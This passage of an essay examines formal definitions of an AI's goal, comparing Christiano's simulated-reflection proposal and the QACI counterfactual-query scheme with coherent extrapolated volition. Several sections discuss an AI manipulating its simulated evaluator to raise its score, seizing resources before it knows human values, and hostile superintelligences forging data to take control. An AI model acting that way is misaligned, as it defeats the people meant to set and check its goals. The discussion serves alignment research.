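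The resulting definition meets the standard of exactness that the 2004 essay did not. Christiano claims only that the goal is "not terrible", by which he means that pursuing it without caveats or restrictions does not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He told LessWrong readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition at least lets people state their objections precisely.

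### How the definition compares with CEV

Christiano expects that among the first things the person would create are extremely pleasant surroundings to work in and a community. Its members could be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The process therefore starts with Fred's recorded brain but can draw on other minds. If the real Fred's descendants redesign their own minds, the simulated Fred can create minds like theirs and consult them.

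Most of CEV's clauses become things that Fred may or may not do.

| Part of CEV | Status | What happens in Christiano's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Defined | The data and the shortest-program rule pick out Fred |
| Knew more | Delegated | Fred can compute almost anything but must decide what to look for |
| Thought faster | Partly defined | The computing power is unlimited; Fred decides whether to enhance himself |
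| More the people we wished we were | Delegated | Fred decides how to change himself |
| Grown up farther together | Delegated | Fred may create companions or stay alone |
| Duration | Delegated | Deliberation ends when Fred submits an answer |
| Coherence and aggregation | Delegated | Fred decides whose wishes count and how to combine them |
| Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish | Delegated | Fred may design a better procedure and submit its output |
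| Spread, muddle and distance | Missing, unless Fred measures them | The AI uses Fred's answer however much it depended on chance |
| Safe failure | Missing | Nothing tells the AI to call a programmer if the deliberation goes wrong |

The definition starts from one person, Fred, so everyone else's wishes count only if he includes them. He might reconstruct all eight billion people and hold a vote, or decide that only his family matters, and the formula would work equally well either way.

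How much this matters depends on whether different people would reach the same values. A commenter on *The formal goal is a pointer*, which discusses a later scheme with the same feature, was 60% confident that Mao Zedong, the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried and just about everyone else would converge to nearly the same values if they were rational enough. The commenter added that if they wouldn't, the only sure protection is to be the person whose values the AI extrapolates. Even this optimistic view leaves a 40% chance of a serious problem, and the 60% is one person's guess. CEV has an advantage here because it includes everyone from the start, so it can't leave someone out just because Fred didn't think of them.

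A conscientious Fred might still favour the wrong people. If people's considered values include a large selfish component, the simulated Fred's selfish wishes would concern himself, so he could direct the AI to look after him and his companions instead of the biological humans outside. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* who raised this problem thought that CEV would also have trouble with selfish values, because "me" refers to someone else after copying. Impartiality doesn't solve the problem, because if Fred creates a trillion simulated people and counts everyone equally, they outweigh the people outside, as Dr. Evil's copies would.

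Christiano noticed a related effect in his own case. If he found himself with an apparently infinitely powerful computer, he would realize he was in a hypothetical situation, and this would change his views about the moral importance of people in hypotheticals. An environment meant to help Fred work out his values can therefore also give him new ones.

### Whether the shortest program is Fred

A program can reproduce everything in Fred's record and still behave unlike Fred afterwards. The record covers his ordinary life, or perhaps some time in a scanner. The definition relies on how the program would behave during centuries in front of an infinitely powerful computer, where its inputs would be unlike anything in the record.

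Christiano warned that the shortest program may describe the whole universe instead of Fred's brain. Describing his brain directly might take $10^{14}$ bits, while describing the universe's laws and starting conditions, plus a pointer to Fred, might take only 10,000. The shorter program would reproduce the record, but Fred never sat down at the hypothetical computer in that universe. To produce his responses to the computer, the program needs a rule for inserting new inputs into his history. Two equally short rules could agree on the record and still produce different answers.

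In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano identified a more worrying possibility. Someone with far greater computing resources might be simulating Fred's experiment. They could predict what it will record and, if they can also alter Fred's surroundings, control the results without his noticing. A sophisticated agent who knew that others were using such a definition would have a motive to do this. The program that best fits the data might then describe Fred as these outsiders present him, and it could start outputting their preferred answers as soon as the record ends. Changing the measure of simplicity might fix some of these problems, but there doesn't seem to be a general solution.

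Christiano later responded to another common worry, that human minds are too fragile to specify because a slightly wrong simulation would soon produce nonsense. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he argues that this fragility makes the task easier, since a model that makes bad predictions is quick to rule out. For example, a faulty model that matches each of Fred's responses with 99% probability has only about a 0.004% chance of matching a thousand in a row. This is a good reply about accidental errors, but it doesn't help with a program that matches Fred perfectly up to the last recorded response and only then departs from him, since that program fits all the earlier data as well as Fred does.

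The blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that even an honest attempt to model Fred involves moral choices. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at thinking, so a modeller might leave it out. But the capacity to be hungry may also help people sympathize with others who suffer. The modeller could instead include hunger but have Fred make no decisions while he is hungry. The essay's author thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, and someone would have to decide whether to simulate a body that can do these things. Christiano's rule avoids some of these choices by automatically selecting the shortest program, but someone still has to decide what to record and which connection between the program and the computer counts as Fred typing.

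### Centuries alone with a computer

Fred starts in something close to the padded cell that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined kidnapping someone and making them spend the rest of their life on an easy moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years, the captive might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Remedies have side effects. Removing the capacity for resentment or boredom changes the person, entertainment could distract them or alter their values, and ending the simulation when they answer would give them a reason to think about their own death instead of the question.

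Christiano replied that the captive has a poor environment and Fred would have an excellent one, with good company. This deals with much of the loneliness, but it makes Fred responsible for designing a society. The commenter answered that small early decisions about the environment could have large effects on later ones, and that the work itself might change Fred's character. Fred might also create an attractive companion, go on to more intense pleasures and put off the question indefinitely. Another participant thought that one person could not build a productive community while preventing their own values from drifting, and called the task "far too hard".

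Even a small risk adds up over such long periods. If Fred has a 0.1% chance each year of permanently changing in a way his present self would deplore, the chance that this has happened after a thousand years is about 63%. He could reduce the risk by saving a copy of himself from the first day and periodically asking it to review his work. But the copy won't have done the thousand years of thinking, so it may reject a real improvement, as the Last Judge might.

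Fred must also be capable enough to manage all this. One early reader said that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent human wouldn't. Another suggested testing whether the procedure passes sanity checks under ideal conditions. Researchers with working brain emulations could run it for a simulated week and look for obvious failures, but they could not check the centuries that follow in the same way.

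### Influence from the AI

Wei Dai, who wrote the story about Dr. Evil, objected that the AI might influence Fred. The AI benefits if Fred submits a definition that is easy to maximize, or just a large number. It can't send him a message, because he exists only in a calculation. But if Fred simulates the AI to decide how to reward it, he sees how it behaves, and it could choose its behaviour to influence him. Dai came to regard this as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

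Another participant in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation* answered that the AI has no control over a program that takes no input from it. Fred should therefore accept no outside input, and should not run this AI on his computer, just as he should not run any other dangerous AI. This is sound advice for the early stages, but Christiano added that Fred does let the AI in once he is powerful enough, because a number can guide the AI only if the calculation behind it depends on what the AI does.

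The other participant then said that the AI is meant to control the final score, as a student controls the mark on an exam, but not the people who write the marking scheme. If Fred and his companions finish the scheme before they examine the AI's behaviour, the AI can raise its score only by doing what the scheme rewards. This answers Dai's objection as long as they keep to that order. But nothing in the formula enforces the order, so Fred has to know about this precaution and follow it. He might also need to study the AI first to write a scheme that it can't exploit.

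One can also see the arrangement as a trade. The AI has power over the real world, but its only objective is $u$, while the simulated people determine $u$ but care about the real world. If all goes well, they give the AI a high number in return for a good world. Fred seems to have the stronger position, since he loses nothing by withholding a high number. He loses that advantage if the AI can credibly threaten the people outside, because he cares about them and their welfare isn't part of the AI's objective.

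### Acting before Fred has answered

The AI can't calculate $u$, so it has to act on estimates. On LessWrong, a defender of the proposal pointed out that the AI only has to reason about the likely result of Fred's deliberation without running it, as a person can predict that Fred would condemn torture without simulating his brain. Christiano hoped that any AI able to follow human reasoning about the definition would draw the same conclusion.

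A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* used a cryptographic hash to test this hope. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and with a good hash it is practically impossible to recover the file from the code. Suppose the programmers give the AI only the hash of Fred's brain data, and define Fred by a brute-force search for the data that produces it. Unless two files happen to share a hash, this definition refers to the same Fred as the brain data itself. People who know how the programmers made the hash can still predict that Fred would condemn torture. The AI can't learn this from the formula, so even an exact definition can give the machine that uses it almost no information.

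The proposed remedy was that the AI would recognize that humans are good at predicting other humans, then borrow their models or ask them. The commenter replied that the AI must already understand humans fairly well to do this, and that it is unclear what the AI would ask, since nobody knows how to formalize "torture". This part of the objection is weaker today, because language models learn a great deal about human judgments from text before anyone gives them a goal. The AI would still have to connect that knowledge to the formula by working out that the program $H$ describes a man in its own world. Christiano called this kind of inference the "sketchy part" of the proposal.

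Until it makes that connection, the AI might do great harm. One commenter feared that it would "eat the universe" to get enough computing power to find out what Fred wants. Another replied that an AI smart enough to see how taking over the world would serve its goal could also see that it should do so without destroying anything.

A simple calculation supports the reply, within limits. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that Fred wants the people on Earth to survive. It expects $u$ to be 0.8 if it leaves the planet alone. If it dismantles the planet for computers, it expects $u$ to be 1 if Fred doesn't mind and 0 if he does. Dismantling the planet therefore has an expected value of 0.1, and the AI leaves it alone. If the AI thought there was only a 10% chance that Fred would mind, the expected value would be 0.9 and it would go ahead. The AI therefore needs a roughly correct idea of human values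 before it acts on a large scale.

### Simulated people who may be conscious

Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that a detailed simulation of a person might be a person. Writing down Christiano's definition harms nobody, since $H$ and $M$ are mathematical objects that nobody has to run. But an AI could do harm if it estimates $u$ by running emulations of Fred. The best way to predict a thousand years of his thought may be to simulate many of those years in detail, including the ones in which he goes mad.

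Consciousness also affects what Fred can do. To reconstruct other people by brute force, he would have to simulate vast numbers of possible worlds until he found one like Earth, and many of those worlds would contain terrible suffering. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* argued that no moral person would do this. People outside might not care, because they regard the worlds as hypothetical, but Fred is in the same position as the people he would create. If the commenter is right, a scrupulous Fred would have much less information about other people than a ruthless one, which is a problem because the definition depends on him to represent them.

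In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if developers create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both making them dangerous and mistreating them. An emulation of Fred is a clear case, because he would be made to work on someone else's problem, possibly for centuries, without his consent. It would help if the programmers recorded only a volunteer, although the volunteer would be consenting on behalf of all later copies.

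### Christiano's later versions

Christiano later distinguished two ideas in the 2012 post. One is to specify a person by the simplest model of their inputs and outputs. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he says that other approaches have mostly superseded this idea and that it was never really necessary. He considers the other idea, which he calls *explicit extrapolation*, more important. It means finding out what someone would want by seeing what they would actually do in a favourable environment. He also advises against deriving values directly from a model of a mind, and recommends using the model to support an indirect instruction, such as to do whatever people want and to ask them when the time comes.

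In a later post hosted on Arbital, Christiano scores actions instead of worlds, so that $U'(a)$ is how good he would judge action $a$ to be after idealized reflection. The programmers then don't have to decide in advance how the AI should assign probabilities to worlds or calculate the effects of an action, because he could settle those questions while reflecting. The reflection has to be good enough to foresee what an action would do, but Christiano argues that it only needs to be as wise as the AI. If an action has a hidden benefit that the AI can't anticipate, including the benefit in $U'$ wouldn't change what the AI does. He was less sure that scoring actions would suit every design, since an advanced AI might be organized around maximizing the utility of worlds.

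*Implementing our considered judgment* replaces centuries of deliberation with many short deliberations. Let $J$ be a function from questions to answers. Christiano gets two days to answer a question and may query $J$ as often as he likes. His answers define a new function, $R[J]$, which should be at least as good as $J$ because he can use $J$ and also think for himself. If $J = R[J]$, further reflection changes nothing, and $J$ represents his considered judgment.

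At least one such $J$ always exists if its answers may be random. With a finite number of possible questions and answers, $J$ is a list of probabilities, and small changes in those probabilities cause only small changes in $R[J]$. The map from $J$ to $R[J]$ is therefore continuous, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged.

The equation may have more than one solution, however. If Fred took Christiano's place and always repeated $J$'s answers, every $J$ would satisfy the equation, including one whose answers were nonsense. The solution can become unique if Fred sometimes thinks for himself. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question he copies $J$'s answer half the time, and the other half he thinks for himself and says yes with probability 0.9. If $p$ is the probability that $J$'s answer is yes, a fixed point requires $p = 0.45 + 0.5p$, and the only solution is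 $p = 0.9$.

This version has a practical advantage over the 2012 one. Anyone who can compute $J$ can find $R[J]$ for a particular question by giving a real person a few days to answer it, so a developer could check a trained system's answers one at a time. It also avoids leaving one mind alone for centuries, since every question starts with the same rested person. But that person relies on answers from $J$, so a persuasive mistake in one two-day session could spread to all the others.

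*Human arguments and AI control* comes closer to a usable standard. It compares judging an action after idealized reflection with judging it after hearing AI systems explain its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives in detail. The post describes the second standard as much more actionable, though the first remains useful as a concept. Hearing an explanation covers only a small part of "knew more" and none of the rest of CEV. It also brings back the problem of distinguishing arguments that inform people from arguments that merely persuade them.

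### Whether delegation formalizes CEV

Some critics think Christiano's definition only hides the hard part. One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* called it superficial to create an army of uploaded people to solve a problem that researchers could work on now, and compared this to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to the task. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the AI doesn't have to create the uploaded people, only estimate what they would conclude. But if present-day researchers have no idea how to reach a conclusion, the AI may find it hard to estimate one.

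*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes the stronger criticism that the definition hides moral decisions inside technical ones. It argues that the definition replaces the question of what is right, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with questions such as how long to run the simulation, about which they have no useful intuitions. The essay also objects to making one person a "philosopher-sovereign", and prefers CEV because it is more democratic. Christiano can answer the complaint about duration, since Fred decides when to stop, but the rest is harder to answer because Fred has to be a particular person.

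A participant sympathetic to the approach argued that the simulated people are there to do basic philosophical research that nobody yet knows how to do, so it would be a mistake to specify their methods in detail, beyond some safeguards. The programmers do need to understand from the start how the AI will use the result. On this view, the purpose of the design is to leave the philosophy informal.

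The two sides are partly talking about different things. Apart from the difficulties with $H$, Christiano's formula makes "what would this person conclude in this environment?" an exact question, which the 2004 essay doesn't do. But CEV involves a more specific question, and Christiano's formula would stay the same if Fred ignored that question. So the formula doesn't define coherence, aggregation or growing up together any more exactly than Yudkowsky did.

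Fred could decide to carry out CEV. Suppose the programmers choose as Fred someone who has promised to read the 2004 essay and follow it as well as possible. The essay then has an exact meaning within the definition, because "knew more" means whatever Fred would take it to mean after centuries of thought. Any prose can be made formal in this way, including "do what is right". A different reader might interpret the same words differently, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one reading to another. Delegating to Fred therefore produces a formal objective that may lead to CEV, but it leaves Fred to decide what CEV means.

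That could still be good enough if capable and decent people would nearly all arrive at the same place. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers this possibility, comparing the right values to a bright beacon that would draw travellers down from smaller hills, but judges it too uncertain to stake the future on. If Fred settles on values that are only a reasonable approximation of the right ones, an AI that strongly optimizes his answer could produce a world very unlike the best one.

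In *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson also delegate the hard questions, but replace the simulated environment with a counterfactual about a real person.

### Learned stand-ins

Developers can now train a language model to imitate people without scanning anyone's brain. In 2023 Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment research at OpenAI, proposed simulated deliberative democracy. Groups of people would discuss questions about values, and a language model would learn to imitate their discussions so that it could simulate similar ones about new questions. This proposal includes many people from the beginning, whereas Christiano left their inclusion to Fred. But it gives up exactness, because the output depends on a particular model and its training data instead of a mathematical definition of the participants.

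The natural test of such a model is to compare its predictions with the answers the same people give. The comparison has to allow for people's inconsistency. If Fred gives the same answers to only 80% of questions when asked again two weeks later, a model that matches 68% of his answers does 85% as well as Fred himself.

A high score would show that the model predicts Fred's present opinions well, but CEV depends on opinions he doesn't have yet. In the diamond example, a perfect model of his present answers would give box A, which is his decision, rather than box B, which is his volition. Here the developers could tell both the model and Fred where the diamond is and see whether their answers still agree. They could also compare a simulated discussion with a real one on the same topic, provided the real one takes only hours or days.

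No such comparison is possible for the centuries of reflection in Christiano's definition. Small errors also matter more in a long chain of reasoning than in a survey. If a model has a 95% chance of reproducing each step of Fred's thinking correctly, independently of the others, it has about a 0.6% chance of getting all of a hundred steps right. Some mistakes would be harmless, and Fred might return to the same conclusion by another route. But a formal CEV was supposed to settle whether his conclusions converge in this way, and a model's score on his present answers gives no evidence about that.

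## Counterfactual queries: the QACI definition

A formula can also refer to a person without containing a model of that person. The *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), a definition by Leake and Persson, identifies a file on a real person's computer and depends on what that person would have done if the file had been different.

Suppose the person is Fred. His computer generates several gigabytes of random data, the *question block*, and Fred looks at it. In reality he sees noise and has nothing to answer. But he has agreed that if the block contains a readable question, he will think about it for about a week and store his answer in a second block. The programmers launch the AI only after that week. Its objective depends on what Fred would have stored if the question block had instead contained a request for a good way to score the AI's actions.

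In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake argues against letting the AI question Fred directly, because an AI that waits for a reply could manipulate him or tamper with the interface to get an answer that makes its task easy. It can't interfere with a week that ended before it was launched. Leake took the idea of relying on a past version of the user from Vanessa Kosoy's proposal to infer a person's values from a physical model of the world, but QACI searches for a string of bits instead of values.

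Queries can form a chain to make up for the short interval. In his answer, Fred can request another query whose question block contains his notes. A second Fred reads them at the start of the same week, continues the work and passes on his own notes. A thousand queries add up to about 19 years of work, although each Fred experiences only a week.

### Candidate universes

The definition must pick out Fred's computer without specifying which universe contains it. It therefore covers every starting state $\alpha$ that a certain idealized machine could run, and gives each a weight $P(\alpha)$. Each starting state includes the laws of physics. If $\omega$ and $\omega'$ are two states of the universe that starts from $\alpha$, then $F_\alpha(\omega' \mid \omega)$ is the weight of $\omega'$ as a future of $\omega$.

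Leake and Persson sketch a version in which the machine is a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any quantum algorithm. If our physics is such an algorithm, some input produces our universe. Each extra bit divides an input's weight by about four. Later moments also get less weight. The weight of step $n$ is proportional to $1/(n+1)^2$, so step 100 has about a ten-thousandth of the weight of the first step. If the weight halved at every step instead, step 100 would have less than $10^{-30}$ of the first step's weight, and a planet that took billions of years to form would have almost none.

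The exponent 2 is a free parameter. When a character in Leake's dialogue asks why it isn't some other number, the answer is that "at some point you just have to pick something".

Two further blocks, the *observations* $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, help single out Earth. Leake and Persson suggest filling them with a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's own code and an explanation of QACI. The programmers produce $\mu_1$ before the question block, and $\mu_2$ between the question block and the AI's launch.

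### Finding a block and replacing it

To locate a block $b$ of $n$ bits, the definition looks for two programs that always finish. The first, $f$, splits a world-state into the block and everything else, written $\tau$. The second, $g$, assembles a world-state from a block and the rest. They have to satisfy

$$f(\omega) = (b, \tau), \qquad f(g(b', \tau)) = (b', \tau) \ \text{ for every block } b' \text{ of } n \text{ bits}.$$

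The function $\gamma(b') = g(b', \tau)$ is then a *location* of the block. It takes any other block of the same length and returns a world with that block in place of the original.

Many pairs of programs meet these conditions, so each location gets a weight:

$$\mathrm{Loc}(\gamma) = \sum_{f,\,g,\,\omega} K(f,g)\;\delta(\omega)\;\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{b'} \frac{S(\omega, \gamma(b'))}{R_f + R_g}.$$

$K$ gives more weight to simpler pairs of programs, and $\delta(\omega)$ is the weight of the world-state among the futures being searched. $R_f$ and $R_g$ are the programs' running times on each replacement. For each pair of programs, only the matching states with the highest $\delta$ count, which is meant to favour the earliest ones. $S$ measures how much past the original world shares with the altered one, by adding up every earlier state $p$ that could have led to both:

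$$S(\omega, \omega') = \sum_p F_\alpha(p \mid \alpha)\,F_\alpha(\omega \mid p)\,F_\alpha(\omega' \mid p).$$

The weights of all the locations can add up to much less than 1. The total measures how easy the block is to find in that universe.

A toy world of four bits shows how this works. Suppose the world-state is 1011, the question block is 10, and we want to replace it with 01. Three possible pairs of programs are:

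| Pair | Where $f$ finds 10 | Rest of the world, $\tau$ | World after putting in 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | First two bits | 11 | 0111 |
| Flipped | Last two bits, after flipping the final one | 10 | 1000 |
| Lossy | First two bits | Nothing; $g$ always adds 00 | 0100 |

All three pairs satisfy the conditions, but only the plain one does what the programmers want. The flipped pair locates the block where nobody put it. Under the simplicity measure that Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit of description divides a pair's weight by about four. If the flip takes three extra bits, the flipped pair has about 1/64 of the plain pair's weight.

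The lossy pair erases everything except the question, so in a larger world it would erase Fred too. The conditions allow this because they don't require $g$ to restore the original world when given the original block. Here $g$ returns 1000 instead of 1011.

The shared past $S$ counts against the lossy pair. Suppose the toy world starts as 0000, chance sets the last two bits, and chance later sets the first two, with all outcomes equally likely. The worlds 1011 and 0111 could both have come from 0011, but 1011 and 0100 share only the starting state 0000. If both earlier moments count equally, the average value of $S$ is five times as high for the plain pair. But if the lossy programs were only two bits shorter, simplicity would multiply their weight by 16, and the lossy pair would outweigh the plain one.

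Erasing most of a world as detailed as ours should lose far more shared past, because the altered world would have to diverge from real history very early. Smaller side effects are harder to exclude, because a pair that replaced the question and also made Fred slightly more impatient would lose little shared past. Leake introduces $S$ after admitting that the other conditions leave $f$ and $g$ a lot of freedom, "perhaps too much".

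Locations can also share information through a string $\xi$. For example, $\xi$ might describe how to read a certain laptop's memory from the underlying physics, so that each location only has to add the date and the part of the memory to read.

### Signed answers

Once the question is in place, the definition runs the altered world forward. Suppose the toy Fred answers by overwriting the last two bits with the first two in reverse order. The actual world, 1011, becomes 1001. If the question is 01 instead, the world starts as 0111 and becomes 0110, so his answer is 10.

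In a real universe, nobody knows in advance which answer to look for. The definition therefore considers every possible answer $\pi$ and measures how easy it is to find in the futures of the altered world. A string of zeros would turn up everywhere, so Fred has to mark his answer with a signature that depends on the question $q'$:

$$\mathrm{Sign}(\pi, q') = h(\pi \,\|\, q') \,\|\, \pi.$$

The symbol $\|$ joins two strings, and $h$ is a hash function. Leake and Persson give the signature a length of $2^{31}$ bits, about 268 megabytes. The weight of an answer is then

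$$Q(\pi \mid q') = \sum_{\gamma_r} \mathrm{Loc}(\gamma_r),$$

where the sum covers all locations of the signed answer in the futures of $\gamma_q(q')$, the world in which Fred receives $q'$.

The signature only helps if the programs $f$ and $g$ can't easily produce it themselves. Otherwise $f$ could calculate the signature for an answer Fred never wrote and report that it had found it. Leake and Persson therefore require a hash that takes longer to compute than the correct versions of $f$ and $g$ could feasibly run. It must also be infeasible for the AI to compute by any method, but feasible for people to compute outside the AI. They suggest using a hash that needs a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary computers. The hash should also rarely give two different inputs the same signature.

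The penalty for a slow program is fairly mild, however. The formula divides a program's weight by its running time, but it also divides the weight by four for each extra bit of description. A forgery that ran $10^{20}$ times as long as the honest programs would lose about as much weight as if its description were 33 bits longer. Describing one file on one planet could easily take more than 33 bits.

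### From Fred's answer to a score

Fred's answer has to be a mathematical expression in an agreed formal language. If it doesn't evaluate to an object of the right kind, it doesn't count. Otherwise, the expression takes as input the question block, the observations and the current hypothesis about where Fred is, and returns a function $u$ that scores every available action from 0 to 1.

Because the expression receives the hypothesis, it can run further queries from the same location. Fred can also request a calculation of any length and have the result appear in the next Fred's question block. He doesn't have to wait for it, because the calculation is part of the definition and doesn't take place during his week.

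Let $\bar{Q}(u)$ be the total weight of the answers that return $u$, rescaled so that the weights for each question location add up to 1. Leake and Persson rescale them so that a hypothesis doesn't lose influence because its answers are hard to find. Combining all the hypotheses gives

$$W(u) = \sum P(\alpha)\,K(\xi)\,\mathrm{Loc}(\gamma_{\mu_1})\,\mathrm{Loc}(\gamma_{\mu_2})\,\mathrm{Loc}(\gamma_q)\;\bar{Q}(u).$$

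The sum runs over starting states, shared descriptions, and locations of the two observations and the question. The second observation must come after the question. If the scoring functions are averaged, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\mathrm{Score}(a) = \sum_u W(u)\,u(a).$$

The AI then looks for one action with a high score, and the programmers carry it out. Leake suggests the action could be a command for a Linux computer, and expects it to build and launch a better AI.

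The average combines hypotheses about where the question is and what Fred would answer, not the wishes of different people. If the AI is 70% sure that Fred would recommend one policy and 30% sure that he would recommend another, it weights those answers 70 to 30. Fred must decide whether to include other people and how to compare their wishes, so all the problems of aggregation remain for him to resolve.

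Averaging also loses information that CEV would use. If half of the possible Freds give an action a score of 1 and half give it 0, its average is 0.5, the same as for an action that every Fred scores at 0.5. Yudkowsky would count the first case as high spread, and therefore a reason for caution, but the AI treats the two actions as equally good.

### What the authors leave open

Leake and Persson believe their formalization fills in most of the critical details. Its central operations are explicit, but several parts are still placeholders.

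| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Location, queries and weights on hypotheses | Explicit formulas |
| Physics | A sketch, with a choice of machine still to make |
| Simplicity measure | A suggested formula that also depends on a choice of machine |
| Hash function | A list of requirements |
| Language for Fred's answers | "Some formal language" |
| Observations | Examples of what they might contain |
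| Rule for composing scores | Averaging, or possibly a bargaining rule named Rose |
| The AI | Assumed to exist |

Leake and Persson mark the composition rule with a symbol that means "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure". They consider the Rose rule because it might make scoring functions less able to threaten each other. Different rules can lead to different actions even when the scoring functions are the same.

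The language for Fred's answers must also avoid paradoxes of self-reference. Fred's expressions must be able to evaluate the answers of other Freds. If they could evaluate every expression in the language, including themselves, Fred might submit "score an action 1 if this expression scores it 0, and 0 otherwise". No score satisfies that instruction. In a closely related result from the 1930s, Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define its own truth. One solution is to assign each answer a level and let it evaluate only answers at lower levels. This would still allow chains of queries, but the designers would have to add the restriction to the language.

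QACI is a formal objective once someone fills in the placeholders. Until then it is a family of objectives, and different members might recommend different actions. The completed objective is not computable, because no program can tell in every case whether $f$ and $g$ always finish.

### QACI as an implementation of CEV

In Leake's dialogue, one character asks whether QACI is like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), but for actions. The character who presents the plan replies that she thinks of it as "an implementation of CEV", because it lets its user run a *long reflection*, an extended deliberation about values before anyone acts on them.

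The character who asks this also worries that using a past version of Fred would lock in his present values. The reply distinguishes Fred's opinions from his standards for changing them. A reasonable Fred would ask for people to be able to reflect on their own values, and for philosophy to continue so that they can resolve their conflicts, rather than for everyone to watch the most popular television programme of 2023. He would want some standards to stay fixed, such as one that stopped him from becoming someone who wants everybody to suffer as much as possible.

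This resembles CEV's last two clauses, but the formula doesn't require Fred to reason this way. It fixes his starting state at the moment the question block appeared. The physical arrangement sets the length of each query, and Fred chooses how many queries to run. He also decides what to learn, whether to improve himself and whose wishes to include. If he asked everyone to watch television, QACI would define a score that rewarded it. The dispute over whether Christiano's delegation formalizes CEV or only postpones it applies here too.

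QACI gives Fred better surroundings at the start than Christiano's definition does. He spends the week on Earth, where he can talk to colleagues, use a library and go home in the evening, and he doesn't have to design a society during that week. But other people only advise him, and he alone writes the answer.

### Wrong and hostile locations

The formula may pick out the wrong file. An early outline of the definition, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, predicts that most pairs of programs will return garbage when applied to altered worlds. The hope is that the correct locations will produce a consistent signal and the rest will mostly cancel out. The outline also suggests asking Fred to compare actions in pairs, because if he prefers $a$ to $b$ in whichever order he sees them, that is better evidence of a real preference than a single number.

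Restricting scores to the range from 0 to 1 keeps a faulty location from dominating the average with an enormous score. But a hostile location could still influence the choice. Suppose it has 10% of the weight and Fred's real location has 90%. Fred scores action X at 0.95 and action Y at 0.90, and the hostile location scores X at 0 and Y at 1. The averages are 0.855 for X and 0.91 for Y, so Y wins. A hostile location with little weight can therefore determine which action wins among those Fred scores nearly as high as the best. This is harmless only if Fred's scores clearly separate the acceptable actions from the dangerous ones.

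Leake expects hostile locations to come mainly from superintelligences, either alien or built on Earth, that forge blocks to take control of the AI. Christiano had a similar worry about outsiders who simulate Fred's surroundings. As defences, QACI favours the earliest matching states, places the question between two observations and might use a composition rule that resists threats. These should help against a later AI on Earth that fills the future with forged answers, because Fred's own answer would come first.

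Leake asks whether an alien superintelligence could forge any block if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. On this interpretation, every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Suppose Fred generates his block with 100 quantum coin tosses. The branches in which he gets exactly this block have $2^{-100}$ of his total weight. Aliens who toss 100 coins get the same block in $2^{-100}$ of theirs. A longer block reduces both shares by the same factor, so length does not protect against this kind of forgery. The observations may face the same difficulty, and Leake lists the problem as open.

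In each counterfactual, the rest of the world continues as usual, so somebody might also launch a dangerous AI during the week, before Fred has stored his answer. Leake lists this as another unsolved problem.

### One person and one week

Fred might fail to answer for ordinary reasons. A character in Leake's dialogue asks what happens if a truck hits Fred. The reply is that Fred can arrange many queries in a network, so that later Freds notice a missing or incoherent answer and use another instead.

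Running queries in parallel works well if their failures are independent. If each query has a 1% chance of failing, a chain of 100 queries has a 63% chance of breaking somewhere. If each step instead runs three queries and breaks only when all three fail, the chance falls to about 0.01%. But every query starts with Fred at the same moment, so if the power was going to fail in his building on Tuesday, it may fail in all of them. A network of queries also can't correct a mistake that every version of Fred finds convincing.

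If Fred opens the block and finds a readable question, he will realize that he is probably in a counterfactual, since the real block contains noise. Leake's characters wonder whether this would drive him mad. The reply is that people who understand the situation well enough would act sensibly and cooperate, and the character presenting the plan claims she could do it herself. This is a reason to choose Fred carefully, but nobody can rehearse the experience exactly, because anyone in a rehearsal would know that the question came from an experimenter.

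The choice of Fred matters as much as it does in Christiano's proposal. In the discussion of *The formal goal is a pointer*, a defence of QACI from April 2024, one commenter was uncomfortable with an AI that maximized even their own CEV. The commenter argued that people's values may depend on their situation, and that someone who receives "the keys to the universe" may not deserve their ordinary self's trust. The commenter would rather design a social process that most people could justifiably trust and have the AI refer to that.

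QACI could refer to such a process if an assembly sat at the computer instead of Fred. The mathematics would hardly change, because it locates blocks of data rather than individual minds. But someone would first have to create the assembly and choose its members and voting rules, which are the choices the programmers hoped to delegate.

### Whether an AI could use the score

The exact score depends on the entire histories of many universes, so no AI can calculate it. Leake replies, much as a defender of Christiano's definition did, that an AI can make good guesses about what it can't calculate. It would take an enormous simulation to derive from the laws of physics whether the dialogue's teenage character is thinking about his father or the Pope's uncle, but anyone who knows him would guess his father. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* applies the same reasoning to the score,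 arguing that if a human can guess which actions the process would favour, a more capable AI should be able to guess better.

*The formal goal is a pointer* adds that the formula only has to refer to human values, not contain them. A sufficiently advanced AI will learn what people value anyway, and if the formula works, the AI will recognize that it mostly reduces to those values. But the AI will also recognize if the formula fails, and will still maximize whatever the formula actually refers to. Its ability to make good guesses therefore doesn't protect against a mistake in the definition.

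These replies are convincing for easy cases, such as whether Fred would condemn torture. It is much less clear whether an AI could predict how much weight he would give each of eight billion people, or whether he would choose total or average utility. Its guess about the best action might depend heavily on such questions.

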